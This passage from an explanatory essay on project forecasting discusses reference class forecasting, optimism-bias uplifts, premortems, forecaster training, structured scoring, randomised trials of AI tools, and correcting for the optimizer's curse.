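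In *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (2019), Tim Themsen followed a very large Danish project whose planners used reference class forecasting and still got the cost wrong. He argues that attempts to remove bias are futile because an estimate always depends on the people and interests that produce it. One project is not enough to establish his claim, but it does show that reference class forecasting does not guarantee an accurate estimate. Nearly all of this research concerns construction, so the method's benefit for software is less certain.

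### When there is no good comparison

A hospital buying one of the first AI systems to write patients' notes has no obvious reference class, whereas one buying its tenth scanner can check how the first nine turned out. Flyvbjerg concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, but points out that most projects are new only to the organisation and use technology that others already know.

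For a very new technology, forecasters can look at past projects that were equally novel and complex. Cantarelli and colleagues cite researchers who propose this for fusion power plants, which nobody has built yet. The hospital could compare its AI system with earlier speech recognition software, other hospital IT projects, and products from young companies. If typical overruns in these classes were 10%, 40% and 90%, that spread would justify a wide forecast range. If forecasters used only one class, an enthusiast could choose the one with the 10% overrun.

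Narrowing the reference class makes its projects more alike but leaves fewer of them. In the SCL article *Reference Class Forecasting and Realistic Tech Contracts* (2017), the lawyer Michael Bywell says that a class should normally contain at least ten projects and doubts that even large organisations could always find that many. He suggests that the industry pool anonymous records of past IT projects.

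Extreme overruns are a further problem, especially in IT, because a single one can greatly change the mean. In the hospital's list, the project that overran by 300% accounts for more than half of the mean. Without it, the mean overrun would be 27% and the median would fall from 15% to 10%. If it had overrun by 600%, the mean would be 84.5% and the median would still be 15%. A forecaster with ten cases can therefore estimate the typical overrun reasonably well, but not the average. *The Green Book 2026* warns that even a figure high enough to cover 90% of past cases often fails to capture rare disasters.

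Some experts also criticise uplifts for treating different projects alike. The Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), written by a panel, calls estimates of optimism bias "of little value unless they accurately differentiate between projects". This criticism is fair when officials are choosing between projects, because adding 40% to every rail proposal leaves their ranking by cost unchanged. It is too harsh for budgets, because a uniform uplift can correct the average error.

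### How an uplift can backfire

Planners who know that someone will raise their estimate can lower it in advance. *Planning for the planning fallacy* (Grushka-Cockayne, Read and De Reyck, 2012) gives a hypothetical example in which contractors understate costs by 20% because they expect an uplift of 25%. For a project that should cost £100 million, they submit an estimate of £80 million and the uplift raises it to £100 million, so the uplift only cancels their understatement. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

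Adding an uplift to forecasts that are already accurate makes them too pessimistic. Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues had two sets of project records. Practically every project in one was over budget, while the other showed little or no planning fallacy. An organisation should therefore check how accurate its own past forecasts were before applying a correction based on other organisations' projects.

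Too much pessimism can lead people to reject good projects. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed. It found that reference class forecasting would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

A generous budget may also encourage people to spend it. Under *The Green Book 2026*, officials should not usually give the allowance for remaining risks to the project itself. The organisation keeps the money in reserve instead, so the project team still has a reason to control costs.

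### Imagining that the project has failed

A premortem is a meeting, held before the final decision, in which everyone assumes that the project has failed. The psychologist Gary Klein, who devised it, has each person spend a few minutes writing down why it failed. They then read out their reasons and look for ways to strengthen the plan. The method makes it acceptable for doubters to speak and directs attention to obstacles, which people seldom consider when planning their own work.

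Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) randomly assigned 178 people to different ways of evaluating a plan for a flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others criticised the plan, listed its pros and cons, listed only the cons, or did none of these. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan the most. But the experiment did not test whether this made their confidence more accurate, and high confidence might be justified if a plan is good.

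Klein has also written that imagining an event as having already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. That figure comes from 1989 experiments by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, which do not support so strong a claim because they measured the explanations people produced without checking whether they turned out to be right.

A premortem is an easy way to find risks, but it has not been tested as a way to forecast costs. The *Transport Appraisal Review* recommends a similar question: "what is the most likely reason that benefits will not materialise?" For a new booking system, the answer might be that customers keep phoning to book. The buyer can then ask similar businesses how many of their customers still phone.

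### Training forecasters

Forecasting tournaments provide some of the best evidence on training forecasters because they score thousands of predictions against what happened. In a four-year series funded by the American intelligence services, volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events around the world. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) report that the organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to a course lasting less than an hour. It taught them to look for comparable cases, average different estimates, update their forecasts and learn from their mistakes.

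Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6–11% better than untrained ones in each of the four years. If an untrained forecaster scored 0.200, a trained one would score between 0.178 and 0.188. The improvement is modest but worthwhile for an hour of training. The experiment doesn't show which part of the course helped.

Most tournament questions had answers within months, but forecasts of a technology's cost or spread may take years to check. An organisation can give managers faster feedback by asking them to forecast events in the next few weeks, such as how many staff will log in to a new system by Friday, and showing them their scores. This kind of practice teaches people how wide their ranges should be, but briefing experts on wider influences has not been shown to do so.

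Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested training to reduce particular biases. Participants either played a computer game that gave them personal feedback or watched a video. One experiment covered anchoring, representativeness and assuming that others think as we do. Another covered three more biases, including looking for evidence that confirms one's beliefs. The table gives the smallest reduction in bias they found for each kind of training.

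| Training | Straight afterwards | At least two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 32% | 24% |
| Video | 19% | 19% |

These results are better than those of simple warnings, perhaps because participants practised on examples and the game showed them their errors. However, the tests used problems much like those in the training. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether the training helped with a different kind of problem by giving 290 business students a case about whether to enter a car in a race. Students who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option, which looked better at first. Neither study tested forecasts of what a technology would cost or how long it would take.

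### Scoring one aspect at a time

Besides training forecasters, an organisation can change the order in which people make judgements. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony (2019) propose that before managers look closely at any option, they choose a handful of aspects to assess. Different people or teams then score each aspect separately, using facts and comparisons with similar cases. Nobody discusses the overall decision until all the scores are in.

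Having different people score each part of a technology from separate evidence is meant to stop a first impression from deciding the whole evaluation. If one manager scores the cost of a payroll system from past bills, and another scores its installation from interviews with existing customers, an impressive demonstration has less influence on either score.

The evidence for separate scoring comes mainly from hiring. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) reanalysed earlier research and estimated that structured interviews correlate 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. But structured interviews also ask every candidate the same questions, so separate scoring may explain only part of the difference. Nobody has shown an equally large improvement in decisions about technology.

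The final judgement can be intuitive. Kahneman designed an interview for the Israeli army in which interviewers scored six traits one by one and then gave an intuitive overall rating. He recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that this overall rating predicted soldiers' performance as well as the sum of the six scores did. Intuition seems to have been useful once the interviewers had collected the facts.

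### Trying the tool instead of forecasting its benefit

An organisation can sometimes measure a benefit instead of predicting it. For example, a law firm considering an AI tool for checking contracts could take 100 similar contracts, randomly select 50 for staff to check with the tool, and have staff check the rest without it. Because the selection is random, hard contracts are equally likely to fall in either group, so the difference in average checking time is a fair estimate of the time the tool saves per contract. Measuring is useful because people can badly misjudge a tool's effect even after using it, as METR's first trial showed.

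The estimate will still be uncertain. If the time per contract has a standard deviation of *s* in both groups, and each group contains *n* contracts, the standard error of the difference is

standard error = *s* × √(2 ÷ *n*)

With a standard deviation of 30 minutes and 50 contracts in each group, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is 6 minutes, and the margin of error is about twice that. A measured saving of 15 minutes would mean a true saving of between 3 and 27 minutes. With 200 contracts in each group, the range would narrow to between 9 and 21 minutes. These ranges assume that the contracts are independent, so they would be too narrow if two or three people did all the checking.

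Small trials can easily miss rare but serious errors. If staff check 50 contracts with the tool and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of finding none in 50 contracts. At a 6% error rate, a firm that checks 10,000 contracts a year would face about 600 serious errors.

A short trial may also miss benefits that grow as staff learn or as the supplier improves the tool, and it will miss most of those that depend on reorganising the firm. It is also weak evidence of how widely a tool will be used, since a messaging system that ten people find useless might be valuable once all their colleagues have it. The trial can therefore replace a forecast of the saving per contract, but the firm still has to forecast the cost of a full installation, the schedule and how many lawyers will use the tool.

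A phased rollout can fill some of these gaps. If the firm has 20 offices and can install the tool in only five at a time, it can choose the order at random and compare offices that have the tool with those still waiting. *The Green Book 2026* lists pilots and phased rollouts among the options for carrying out a proposal, and recommends pilot studies to reduce uncertainty.

### Matching the method to the cause

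These methods address different causes of error, so an organisation that misidentifies the cause may choose the wrong method. In the table, "selection" means the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best usually has an estimate that is too favourable.

| Method | Optimism | Overprecision | Incentives | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Yes | Yes, if forecasters use the full distribution | Only if independent people do it | On average |
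| Premortem | Probably | Possibly | No | No |
| Calibration training | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Training against biases | Possibly | Untested | No | No |
| Separate scores for each aspect | Possibly | No | No | No |
| Randomised trial | Yes, for benefits | Yes, if managers use the margin of error | Partly | Only with a second trial |
| Independent review and penalties | A little | A little | Yes | No |

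Kahneman told Park that reference class forecasting reduces both honest optimism and deliberate understatement because it replaces planners' opinions with past results, as long as independent agencies check the forecasts. Flyvbjerg, however, thought it had little potential where planners benefit from a false forecast, since they don't want to use it. He proposed independent reviews, financial risk for forecasters, and professional or even criminal penalties for people who repeatedly mislead.

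Park sees the British results as support for Kahneman. But the government required the method and controlled the money, so cities could not ignore the uplift. The results may therefore show that the method works when someone with power enforces it, which is close to Flyvbjerg's view.

Selection calls for a different correction. Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards the average for similar options:

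corrected estimate = average + *w* × (estimate − average)

Here *w* is the variance of the true costs divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimating errors. Suppose similar systems cost £1 million on average, with a standard deviation of £100,000 in their true costs and £200,000 in the estimating errors. Then *w* is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2, and the expected cost of a system estimated at £700,000 is £940,000. An estimate that is much more reliable than the others moves less towards the average, so the adjustment can change how the systems rank.

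If a firm tests ten tools and buys the one with the largest measured saving, that saving probably reflects luck as well as the tool's quality. A second trial of that tool alone, on new tasks, gives an estimate not inflated by luck in the first trial.
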